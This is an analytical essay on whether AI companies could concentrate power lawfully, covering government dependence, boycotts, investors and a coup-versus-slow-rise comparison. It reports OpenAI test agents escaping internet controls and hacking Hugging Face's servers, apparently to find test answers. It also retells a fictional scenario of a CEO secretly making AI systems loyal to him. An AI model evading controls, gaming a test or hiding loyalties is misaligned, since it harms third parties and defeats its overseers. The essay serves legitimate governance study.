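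In the model that Grillo, Luo and their colleagues describe, the incumbent can tilt the system in his favour in each period. φ is the probability that he keeps office even if voters want him out. It starts at 0, and each act of subversion moves it to a random value at least as high as before. If φ reached 0.8, voters who turned against him would have a one in five chance of removing him.

The voters in this model want policies close to their own views and do not value democracy for its own sake. In each period they face a new challenger, who may share their views or may be further from them than the incumbent is. When the challenger is worse, voters get better policies today by keeping the incumbent. But if the incumbent is subverting democracy, he will be harder to remove when a good challenger appears.

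If the incumbent is popular enough, voters expect him to be better than most challengers, so they care little about being able to replace him. They keep supporting him while he makes himself almost impossible to remove. A very unpopular incumbent also subverts democracy, because he has no other hope of staying in office. Grillo and colleagues conclude that backsliding is associated with both very high and very low electoral security.

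A government that buys AI is somewhat like these voters. Its supplier is the incumbent, other AI companies are the challengers, and φ is the chance that the government can't switch even if it wants to. If one supplier nearly always has the best model, officials may knowingly accept growing dependence on it because they see little reason to switch. That supplier would then be the most likely to become irreplaceable.

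The comparison is limited because a supplier usually can't rig a ministry's purchasing decision the way a president can rig the election that would remove him. A government can also reduce φ by paying for a second system, whereas φ never falls in the model.

Another model in the same review, by Howell and colleagues, explains why legislators or judges might let a leader expand his authority. They disagree with him in normal times but would want him to have extra powers in an emergency, and they don't know which is coming. So they accept a small expansion. If they reject a later one, his authority stays where the previous expansion left it, so he can always ask for a little more.

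Fear of China could have a similar effect on Congress, which might let an AI company take on one more military task in case a war made it necessary. If Congress later refused to approve a sixth contract, the first five would remain in force. In the numerical example, each intervention would then remove only 1 unit of harm at a cost of 3, so it would never be worthwhile, even to an official who added up the harm from every contract.

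### What governments did in 2026

The sharpest clash so far between a government and a frontier AI company began in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions from its contract with the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The contract, worth up to $200 million, ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department had told Anthropic to remove these restrictions because it wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

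President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some of them up to six months to switch. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, declared the company a supply-chain risk, which would stop defence contractors from using Claude in their military work. Officials normally reserve that label for suppliers that a foreign enemy might have compromised. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

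Anthropic sued, and the first rulings were split. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures because she thought the government had probably punished the company for speaking out. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under another law, while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

This case supports the sceptics in one respect. Officials thought a private company was trying to tell the military what it could do, and they acted within days, without accusing the company of a crime. They were able to do so partly because another supplier was ready.

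But they were reacting to open defiance, not to Anthropic's growth. A company that wanted influence over the Pentagon could have avoided the dispute by agreeing to the department's terms. A government that punishes only disobedient suppliers will let the obedient ones grow. Anthropic also grew much larger by October despite losing favour in Washington. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot about concentrated power, but do not explain whether the warning is about the company or the government.

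An official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios described the inquiry as being about safety and reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

The commission came closer to acting on companies' power alone in January 2024, when it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. It could do this without suspecting any of them of breaking the law. A year later, its staff published a report on how such partnerships might harm competition. The study informed officials but did not make any company end a partnership.

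The White House preferred an agreement, and on 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and followed a summer of security incidents and calls for restraint from AI executives. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it depends on the companies' continued goodwill. It does not limit how large a company may become or how many agencies it may supply.

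The European Commission can act before there is a scandal or a crime to prosecute. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can demand documents or test a model to investigate a serious risk. But the strictest duties depend on the model's size and danger, not on its maker's power.

Lawful growth alone did not lead a government to take power away from an AI company in any of these cases. That is only weak evidence about the future, because the companies are still small compared with the American state. An official who saw no reason to restrain Anthropic in 2026 might see one if it were ten times as large.

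### What governments could still undo

A late response could still work if the government can undo what has happened. Barnett lists 15 developments that might prevent governments from restraining AI development if they later wanted to. Of these, he rates company influence as reversible and dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. He thinks the release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse.

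He does not argue for the first two ratings separately, but they are plausible. Voters can elect politicians who dislike AI companies, and a company's friends in one administration may have no influence in the next. A ministry whose remaining staff cannot work without AI would recover more slowly.

The ratings are less reassuring together, because Barnett also thinks that influence and dependence worsen each other. A company with political influence can win contracts that deepen the government's dependence on it, and a dependent government has more reason to listen to the company. The influence may then be reversible only while dependence is limited. In the numerical example, the cost of intervention rises because dependence grows.

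However, dependence on AI differs from dependence on one company. The Department of War evidently thought it could do without Anthropic but not without AI. Barnett would let people keep using existing systems so that they lose less when AI development is restrained. A government restraining a company could do something similar, for example by making it license its models to competitors. Customers would keep the product, but the company would lose its control over them.

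Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so Barnett advises governments to act early instead of waiting for clearer signs. This is sensible if early measures impose little burden, as reporting requirements probably do. Breaking up a company is harder to justify on the same grounds.

### Whether there would be time

Almost nobody wants extreme concentration of power, but Hadshar doubted that the majority would prevail. Her main reasons were speed and confusion, but she also gave Qureshi several that apply to a slow rise.

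She told 80,000 Hours that people might find a possible war, unemployment and the question of whether AI systems deserve rights more urgent than who holds power. Voters who had lost their jobs might demand larger payments from the state without asking for stronger checks on the people who make the payments.

Hadshar also expects that outsiders will struggle to learn who has the best models or the most computing power, or what private deals powerful organisations have made. A government can solve part of this problem by requiring disclosure, but only while it is still more powerful than the companies.

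Some people who could resist may accept money instead. If AI makes capital enormously profitable, people who already own a lot of it could become far richer. Hadshar worries that they would give up political influence in return, even if their children could never get it back. The bargain would be riskier than it looked, because without political influence they could do little to protect their new wealth.

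She also points out that people often fail to act on a shared interest. Human extinction would be bad for everyone, yet elites disagree about how much to do about the risk from AI. AI companies and the US government already pursue their own advantage, even though this may encourage others to race against them.

These are reasons resistance could fail, but they don't show that it will. Hadshar recorded the interview in December 2025. Eleven months later, the NBC exit poll showed that AI mattered to most American voters, so they were less distracted than she feared.

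Sceptics can add that a slow route gives a government many chances to react. Suppose the government has a 10% chance each year of deciding to restrain the company. Over 15 years, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. If a plot takes only one year, the chance is 10%.

This advantage shrinks if the government becomes less willing or able to act as it depends more on the company. In an invented example, the yearly chance that the government acts starts at 10% and falls by a fifth each year. The chance that it acts within 15 years is then only 39%, and over longer periods it never rises much above 40%. Extra time therefore helps most at the beginning.

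Hadshar accepts part of the sceptics' reply, in that she would expect institutions to respond in time if change continued at its present speed. She doesn't think the speed will stay the same, since even fairly moderate progress in AI could make events much harder to follow. She also suspects that damage to public understanding may matter more if change is slower, because manipulation and confusion take time to turn into power.

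Slow automation might at first make some people more powerful. If AI replaced office workers long before it could replace builders and nurses, manual workers could demand higher wages and threaten to strike. Hadshar sees this as a chance to strengthen institutions before most people lose their bargaining power.

The oil states offer some evidence on whether strong institutions would survive such a change. Norway was already a solid democracy when it became rich from oil, and it remained one. But Hadshar puts oil's share of Norwegian government revenue at about 30%, against something like 70% in the Gulf states. Norway may have stayed democratic because of its institutions or because it never depended on oil as heavily as they do.

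### The state as customer and protector

A government that needs an AI company to do well has reason to support it, which reverses the sceptics' argument that the state would step in to restrain it. An official who has built a department around one company's AI will not want that company broken up. If the company ran short of money, the government might rescue it, as several governments rescued banks in 2008. It might also protect the company from foreign competitors, discourage other countries from fining it, and classify the details of its work. Each of these decisions could be reasonable, and the company would not need secret influence over the officials who made them.

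Dependence could also weaken the government's ability to inspect what it buys. Hadshar imagines an AI provider so far ahead of everyone else that the only systems capable of checking its products might be its own, and a biased system is bad at detecting its own bias. Even with plenty of time and good intentions, the military could be unable to check the products properly.

Hadshar is only partly reassured by Qureshi's point that military procurement is slow. Governments can move quickly when frightened, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb in a few years. An army that resists AI for a long time may never learn how to check it, and may then adopt it in a hurry because an enemy has. Hadshar would prefer a steady, moderate pace of adoption.

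A customer can also be a check on its supplier. The US government is a large enough customer to insist on inspections, demand the right to move its data elsewhere, and split its orders between several companies. This may cost more in the short run, but it would make intervention easier later. The state is therefore more likely to protect a company that has long been its only supplier.

### When intervention strengthens the president

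A government that restrains an AI company may move power to the president rather than spread it more widely. Hadshar warns that government oversight of AI companies could make a company takeover less likely while making it easier for officials to abuse their own position. Even a test for secret loyalties might have this effect, because it would also reveal any hidden way a well-meaning company had built to disable its systems if a government used them to seize power.

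In the dispute over Claude, Anthropic's restrictions gave a private company's unelected executives some control over what the American government could do. But the restrictions were also an obstacle to mass surveillance. If every supplier dropped such terms, companies would have less power over the president, who might then gain power over everyone else. Congress could settle the question better than either side by passing a law on what kinds of surveillance to allow.

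Legislators may not know what a president wants the power for. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Chiopris and others in which voters cannot tell a closet autocrat from an ideologue who only wants to change policy, because both propose the same reform. Voters can protect themselves by accepting only modest reforms, but then they miss some changes they would have liked.

Congress could apply this to AI by giving the president narrower powers than an honest president might need, such as powers that expire after two years or require a judge's approval. The government would then act more slowly against a company that really was dangerous.

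Qureshi pressed Hadshar on whether to trust companies or governments more, and she said she had no robust answer. Some people would prefer to be ruled by Google because they expect it to be competent, while others would choose the US government because it has stronger checks. Hadshar would rather strengthen several institutions at once. She told 80,000 Hours that legislatures, courts and investigative journalists should have access to very good AI, so that the executive branch is not the only part of government able to keep up. She also supports law-following AI and procurement rules with safety checks.

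Another option is to give oversight of AI companies to an agency whose head the president can't easily dismiss. This would be difficult to guarantee in the United States, where the Supreme Court has since 2020 been narrowing Congress's power to protect such officials from dismissal.

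## Whether it would ruin the company's reputation

The last sceptical argument is that customers, staff, investors and voters would all turn on a company they saw grabbing power, and that executives who foresee this won't try. A company depends on people who are free to leave, so it can lose power without any official acting against it.

People can punish a company for what it does only if they notice it, disapprove of it and have some way to withdraw their support. An attempted coup would meet all these conditions almost at once. Everyone would hear about it, and few people outside the plot would approve. Employees who stayed would risk prosecution as accomplices, and investors would own shares in a company whose assets the government was about to freeze. That prospect should deter anyone who thinks they might fail. It matters less to plotters who are sure of success, because they would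 no longer need the company's subscribers once they controlled an army.

People mostly experience a company's lawful growth through things they like. A student gets a free tutor, and a town gets a few hundred construction jobs and perhaps a donation to its school. The company's influence over officials may grow at the same time, but most people have no occasion to notice it.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

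In July 2026, OpenAI got the kind of publicity that ought to drive customers away. While it was testing how well its AI agents could hack, the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers, apparently looking for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July.

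In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

The table compares OpenAI's results in the quarter before the incident with those in the quarter when it happened. The figures come from Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

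| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Paying ChatGPT customers | Slightly fewer | About 100 million |

The paying customers were 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, which implies about 1.2 billion weekly users. Users clearly did not leave en masse. But these figures can't show that the incident did no harm, because nobody knows how OpenAI would have done without it. The Straits Times credits the growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and agents that automate work. If revenue would otherwise have risen by 60%, to $10.7 billion, the incident cost OpenAI $700 million in one quarter, and nobody could tell from the published total.

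Timing alone would also not prove that the incident caused OpenAI's sales to stall in October and November. The $40 billion in annualised revenue reported for August can't be compared directly with the $50 billion for September because, as Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* explains, the August figure included an adjustment to make it comparable with Anthropic's.

The incident is also an imperfect test of the sceptics' argument, since nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack and it gave the company no power. OpenAI's customers had little personal reason to leave, because the service kept working and their data was safe. At most, the figures suggest that customers will put up with alarming news about a supplier when it doesn't affect them directly.

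In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users, and a campaign to delete Facebook followed. The company's revenue still rose by 37% that year, to $55.8 billion, and its daily users grew from 1.40 billion to 1.52 billion. The scandal led Facebook to spend much more on security and to pay a $5 billion fine in 2019, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. But users mostly stayed, probably because their friends did, and some who left moved to Instagram, which Facebook also owned. A chatbot is easier to leave, since it works just as well if the user's friends use a different one.

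### Customers who did leave

Within hours of Anthropic's falling out with the Department of War in February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the department. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. On 28 February, Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before. New downloads fell by 13% that day and a further 5% the next, while downloads of Claude rose by 37% on 27 February and 51% on 28 February. Claude became the most popular app in Apple's American store.

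These are changes over a few days, and they don't show how many people left for good. The campaign said more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but Euronews (2026) notes that this included people who had only shared a message or signed up on its website. TBS News' *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* reports a later claim of 2.5 million, which also relied on pledges and shares. If all 2.5 million had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, or 3% of the $20 billion in annualised revenue with which it began 2026. The true loss was almost certainly much smaller, and revenue in the next quarter was about a third above the January rate.

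Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue that spring, but the boycott was probably not the main reason. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, who rarely choose a supplier because of a social media campaign.

Still, QuitGPT suggests that the public does not always ignore lawful conduct. The contract was legal, and OpenAI announced it. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that some of the people leaving also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a super PAC supporting Trump. But the public was paying unusual attention because two rival companies had just made opposite choices in a very public quarrel, and a ministry's fourth contract renewal will not attract the same attention.

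Tesla, another of Elon Musk's companies, is a stronger case for the sceptics. Musk spent heavily on the 2024 election and then led a drive to cut the federal government, and protesters gathered outside Tesla's showrooms. The company delivered about 1.64 million cars in 2025, down from 1.79 million the year before. Ageing models, Chinese competitors and the end of an American tax credit explain some of the fall, but many buyers said they were avoiding Musk, and they had plenty of other cars to choose from. Musk stayed in politics despite the lost sales, and spent money on the 2026 elections.

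### Disliking a product and using it anyway

In an October 2026 poll, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A person can hold both views and keep paying for an AI assistant. Suppose a subscriber would give up $5 a month to avoid supporting a company she dislikes. She leaves if the next-best assistant is worth $2 a month less to her, but if it is worth $30 less, she stays and her dislike doesn't affect the company's revenue. The threat of a boycott therefore depends on close competitors, and it would weaken as one company pulled far ahead.

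Customers who can't leave can still complain, and AI companies sometimes listen. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 of their posts, about 13% of which described practical dependence on the old model, such as work built around it. One user called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". No other company sold GPT-4o, so these users had no real substitute. OpenAI quickly brought it back for paying customers, but permanently retired it from ChatGPT the following February. Earlier in 2025, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), OpenAI withdrew an update about a week after users complained that it made ChatGPT behave excessively.

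In these cases, though, users wanted a product that OpenAI could profitably sell them. Someone who objects to a company's influence wants it to turn down contracts or stop lobbying, which would probably reduce its profits. Complaints are less likely to achieve this unless customers also threaten to leave, and large organisations are especially poor at making that threat. The manager who picks a bank's AI supplier is judged on cost and reliability, and would have trouble justifying a worse system on the grounds that the better one's supplier has political connections in Washington.

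The sceptics' argument about customers therefore mostly fails when a company gains power slowly, though it holds when the company does something conspicuous and a competitor's product is nearly as good.

### When a good reputation brings power

The weekend that hurt OpenAI helped Anthropic. Its refusal put at risk a government contract worth less than a day's revenue at its October rate, and brought it publicity that advertising could not have bought. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, suggests that OpenAI may have handed its biggest rival a victory by taking the deal. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) goes further and describes Claude's surge in the App Store as a sign that Anthropic's mission fits its commercial interests better than critics had assumed. A few days at the top of an app chart are weak evidence for that claim. Anthropic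 also took a serious risk by defying the Pentagon.

But a reputation for safety can plausibly bring a company power as well as customers. A hospital or ministry that can't judge an AI system for itself may buy from the developer it trusts. Legislators are more likely to ask that developer how to write the rules. Its political donations may also look public-spirited, especially if they go to candidates who want stricter regulation, as Anthropic's did. In these cases, the goodwill that sceptics expect a company to lose instead helps it gain influence.

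This can happen without hypocrisy. If one company really is more careful than its competitors, customers and officials have good reason to prefer it. The danger is that they may then see less need for a second supplier or an independent inspection, and that the company's leaders may sincerely believe their growing influence is good for the world.

A good reputation also restricts the company that has it. Anthropic warned investors that its brand and business could suffer if it failed to manage the risks of AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A company known for caution has more to lose from a careless release than one that never claimed to be careful. But the restriction applies to safety more than to growth. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow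 down only if the whole industry does.

### Staff

Employees see more of a company's plans than its customers do, and they have often objected to lawful ones. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google had broken no law, yet it responded by letting the contract expire and promising not to build AI for weapons. But the Pentagon found other suppliers, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

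AI researchers may have more influence than Google's staff had then, because they are harder to replace. In an essay published by Brookings, a venture capitalist says that losing staff could be fatal to an AI company, and that researchers are the first and last line of defence against dangerous AI. The best researchers earn $5 million a year or more. He concedes that executives control the budgets, and that when people resign because they can't change a company's direction, others take their places. Some who leave start their own AI companies, as Anthropic's founders did.

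Another drawback of resignation is that the people most likely to object leave first. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety, his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads AI safety research there, publicly agreed with him. Axios reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Someone who thinks this may reasonably stay to make the company safer, but the company then keeps their skills.

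Both men were worried about losing control of AI. An employee who worries about his employer's political influence has a more awkward choice, because the company's growth also raises the value of his shares. Staff may also side with their chief executive, as most of OpenAI's did in November 2023. Their power to object therefore limits particular contracts, and perhaps reckless development, but does little to limit growth.

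### Investors

Investors watch a company's growth closely, and most of them bought its shares because they hoped it would grow more. They would abandon a company that attempted a coup, but they want it to dominate its market. For lawful growth, the sceptics' argument is reversed again, because investors reward the conduct that the sceptics expect them to punish.

Investors don't seem easily frightened, either. Anthropic's stock-market filing included 93 pages of risks, among them "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors still bought the shares the following month, and the price briefly fell below the offering price before rising to 45% above it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the risks also included the company's dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's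 own reputation. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought reputation could matter, but it doesn't show how much reputation matters.

SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes the hope that Anthropic's share sale would show whether safety measures make an AI company more or less valuable. The sale couldn't settle this, because the share price also depends on sales, computing costs and market sentiment.

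An investor who does disapprove can sell, but only to somebody else, so the company keeps the money it has already raised. A falling share price still hurts, because it makes new capital and staff bonuses more expensive. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI recently had to reduce its latest funding round and its target valuation while investors were worried about its finances. That was serious pressure, but it came from disappointing sales and large losses, not from investors wanting OpenAI to become less powerful.

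Outside shareholders also cannot easily outvote the people in charge. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The independent trust described earlier elects a majority of the directors, and the founders' votes decide the rest. This arrangement may protect the company's safety mission from investors who want faster profits, but it would also protect the founders if investors became alarmed by their ambitions.

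### Voters and neighbours

The public mostly doesn't trust AI companies. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted to make the companies meet independent safety standards, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. In an Associated Press poll in October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports that distrust of big technology companies crosses party lines.

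People who use AI still seem to want it regulated. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts support for more regulation at 66%, up six points since December 2025, with strong support even among the heaviest users. Opinions of the technology itself are more mixed. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. A change over one month may not last, but it suggests that hostility can fade while people keep using the product.

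Voters' main worries about AI are also somewhat different from the worry that companies will accumulate power. In the poll that asked whether AI was good for society, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure systems and 65% saw a high risk to many jobs. A company could address these fears with safer products and generous payments to people who lost their jobs, and become more powerful by doing so. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% also thought it important to keep competing with China, which gives the companies a popular argument against restraint.

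Voters can elect people who will regulate a company, even though they can't escape its influence by cancelling a subscription. Politicians had reason to take voters seriously after the 2026 elections, but it is hard to turn general dislike into a particular law, especially in the Senate.

Local opposition to data centres avoids that difficulty. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building new ones, and even more oppose them in their own communities. Residents can see from a planning application exactly what a company wants and when they must object, and a town council can refuse it without help from Congress. In October 2025, Microsoft dropped a planned data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents protested. Microsoft had broken no law, and the residents did not need to prove that it was dangerous.

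Microsoft said it would look for another site, and the usual weakness of local resistance is that a company can build elsewhere. Residents also tend to object to noise, water use and electricity bills, so a company can sometimes win them over by paying for its own power supply. But AI companies need enormous amounts of computing capacity, and Anthropic told investors that changing attitudes to data centres could affect its access to electricity and water. The sceptics' argument partly holds for voters. Voters are unlikely to stop a ministry from becoming dependent on one supplier, because few of them will hear about it. But enough local refusals could slow the whole industry, whereas a boycott of one company mostly sends its customers to another.

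## Whether the slow route deserves more concern than a coup

A coup by AI company insiders would probably do more harm than a slow, lawful rise to dominance, but the slow rise is probably more likely. Which deserves more concern also depends on whether people could undo the harm, how much warning they would get and how far they could prevent it. Nobody has measured any of this for an AI company, but invented numbers can show which judgements would change the answer.

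### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose that insiders have a 2% chance of carrying out a successful coup over some period, and set the harm of a coup at 1. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives the coup a score of 0.02. Suppose also that a company has a 10% chance of concentrating power lawfully over the same period, and that this would be 30% as harmful because elections, courts and newspapers would still partly work. The slow route then scores 0.03, so it looks worse.

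However, voters might later reverse some of a company's lawful gains, whereas coup leaders would try to make themselves impossible to remove. If only lasting harm counts, and all the harm from a coup lasts, the slow route scores 0.015 when half its harm lasts and 0.021 when 70% does. It overtakes the coup when more than two-thirds of its harm lasts.

| Chance of lawful concentration | Score if half the harm lasts | Score if 70% of the harm lasts | Compared with 0.020 for the coup |
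|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0075 | 0.0105 | Lower either way |
| 10% | 0.015 | 0.021 | Depends on how much lasts |
| 20% | 0.030 | 0.042 | Higher either way |

People who agree that a coup would be far worse than a slow accumulation of power can still disagree about which risk is greater, because nobody knows to within a factor of two how likely either is.

There are good reasons to rate a coup as more severe. 80,000 Hours thinks that people willing to seize power would quite likely have other bad traits, and might want to cause harm. Becoming dominant by selling software doesn't select for such people in the same way, although unchecked power might corrupt an executive later. But a coup captures only one government, and 80,000 Hours points out that no single government makes all the important decisions. A company can gain influence over dozens of governments at once by selling to them.

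The assumption that a coup is permanent may be too strong, since many past military regimes lasted only a few years. If a fifth of the harm from a coup were reversible, the coup's score would fall to 0.016, and the slow route would score higher once slightly more than half of its harm was lasting. But AI could make either outcome harder to reverse than it was in the past. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did all the work and all the fighting, and a regime run by AI systems would not have to change when its leader died. Both obstacles would be just as great if the machines' owner had bought them all legally.

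The slow route gives much more warning than a coup, but legislators may not act on it if no single step seems to justify a response.

### What has happened to elected governments

The closest thing to data comes from countries whose own soldiers or leaders undermined democracy. Political Violence at Glance's *The Anatomy of Backsliding* reports that coups caused most democratic collapses for much of the period after 1945. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) finds that a democracy's chance of facing a coup attempt fell to a thirty-year low after 1995, and that the chance of a successful one was close to zero in the early 2000s, though both then rose slightly. The remaining plotters were more likely to promise new elections, doing so in 85% of successful coups against democracies after 1990, up from 35% before, but they rarely left the country more democratic than they found it.

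Elected leaders weakened the checks on their own power one at a time and by legal means, which Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement. In Turkey, a 2010 referendum let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014, the government passed a law giving the justice minister more control over the judiciary, and more than 3,000 judges lost their posts within six months. Opponents found it hard to organise because there was rarely a single outrage to protest, and because the leader could say that voters or their representatives had approved each change.

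Bermeo counted coups but not cases of aggrandizement, so her article is better evidence of a shift from coups to aggrandizement than of how much more common aggrandizement has become. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures. It comes from the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which has thousands of experts rate countries on hundreds of questions. In 2025, 44 countries were becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic, compared with 12 and 27 twenty years earlier. Not all of the 44 are slow cases, because the method counts any large decline, including one that begins with a coup.

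These ratings are based on expert judgement. Our World in Data (2022, updated April 2026) compares the leading measures of democracy and concludes that the recent decline is substantial but also uncertain and limited.

Coups have also become more common again in parts of Africa. Soldiers seized power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon between 2020 and 2023. But none of the 13 successful coups that Bermeo (2016) lists in her *Supplemental Material* for 1990 to 2014 took place in a rich country.

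The V-Dem data also support the view that a coup does more immediate harm. Recent declines as deep as the one in the United States in 2025 have typically taken about a decade, according to Nord and colleagues. Since 2000, only six one-year falls in a country's score have been larger than the American one. Five came with military coups, and the sixth when Tunisia's elected president seized extra powers. Re: Russia reports that Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, considers the current wave of decline much slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less violent.

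Countries have a mixed record of reversing democratic decline. Bermeo was fairly hopeful that opponents could regain power as long as some competition between parties survived. She pointed to Venezuela, where the opposition had just won the legislature in 2015, and to Ecuador, where protests and defeats in local elections had helped persuade President Rafael Correa not to run again. Ten years later, V-Dem classed Ecuador as a democracy and Venezuela as an autocracy. Ten of the 18 countries that were becoming more democratic in 2025 were recovering from an earlier decline. But some declines, including those in Russia and Turkey, ended only because the leader had finished building a stable autocracy.

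### Why this is weak evidence about companies

A head of government starts with advantages that no company's chief executive has. He commands the army and the police, appoints officials and often leads the largest party in the legislature. He can also claim to act for the people who elected him. Correa won an average of almost 56% of the vote across three elections, whereas most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. Companies could therefore probably do something similar less often than the frequency of executive aggrandizement suggests.

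Some differences favour the company, though. It faces no elections or term limits, and it can operate in a hundred countries. Its leaders can also keep gaining influence as governing parties change.

Past coups are also a poor guide to what AI company insiders could do. 80,000 Hours mentions that about 150 soldiers overthrew Gabon's president in the 1960s and that ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small groups can succeed by confusing or intimidating anyone who might stop them. This suggests a plot needs fewer people than one might think, but both countries had young, fragile institutions, and the plotters were already inside the army.

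The nearest precedent for rule by a company is the English East India Company, which came to govern much of India. It is a poor example of lawful accumulation, since the company had its own army and won much of its territory by war. But it shows how slowly a state may respond. Parliament began to seriously regulate the company's rule in India in 1773 and did not end it until 1858, when power passed to the British Crown and not to the people of India.

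### A chief executive's quiet takeover

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional story from October 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, combines the two routes. It borrows its timeline from an earlier scenario, AI 2027. In the summer of 2027, the head of OpenBrain, an AI company, worries that the government will push him aside once it understands how powerful his AI is. He secretly makes the company's AI systems loyal to himself.

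The government then creates an oversight committee. He loses his special access to the systems, but they still serve him. In early 2028 the committee, on the AI's advice, lobbies to put all American computing power into one project to stay ahead of China. The president agrees, which effectively closes OpenBrain's competitors. Their chief executives distrust OpenBrain's chief executive and have their own AI examine his, but their AI finds nothing because it is weaker.

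OpenBrain's AI spreads through the economy, the government and the army. It writes the chief executive's speeches, promotes favourable news about him and subtly hampers his opponents. A politician close to him wins the 2028 presidential election and appoints him as an adviser. By then he could probably stage a military coup, but he doesn't need one. He ends up governing the country while the president keeps the title, much as Japan's shoguns governed under the emperor.

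Nearly everything the public can see in this story is legal. The company lobbies, the president uses emergency powers, agencies buy software and voters choose a president. But one hidden act makes all of it serve a single man, so this is not a case of lawful accumulation. An outside observer might have trouble telling the difference.

The AI Futures Project's team members have personal guesses, ranging from 2% to 20%, of the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator. These guesses assume that AI systems do not themselves take over. Someone who gives that assumption an 80% chance would reduce the range to between 1.6% and 16%. The guesses cover only rule by one person, and the team thinks the probability is higher if small groups are included. The guesses also do not separate coups from slower routes.

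The story itself depends on four narrower assumptions: developers learn to give AI systems the goals they intend, nobody can reliably check what goals a system has, one company has a commanding lead, and its chief executive wants power badly enough to take it. The AI Futures Project concedes that the first two are in tension, since a developer who cannot tell what goals a system has will struggle to give it the right ones. The inability to check a system's goals might also deter a plotter, because he could not tell whether an AI was serving him or using him.

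The AI Futures Project also thinks a takeover could happen without secret loyalties, for instance if a few people had far better AI than everyone else. A commenter on a repost of the story found this very unlikely. The commenter guessed that slightly biased media and a little sabotage could multiply the odds of success by ten at most, and that the odds without secret loyalties were too low for this to be enough.

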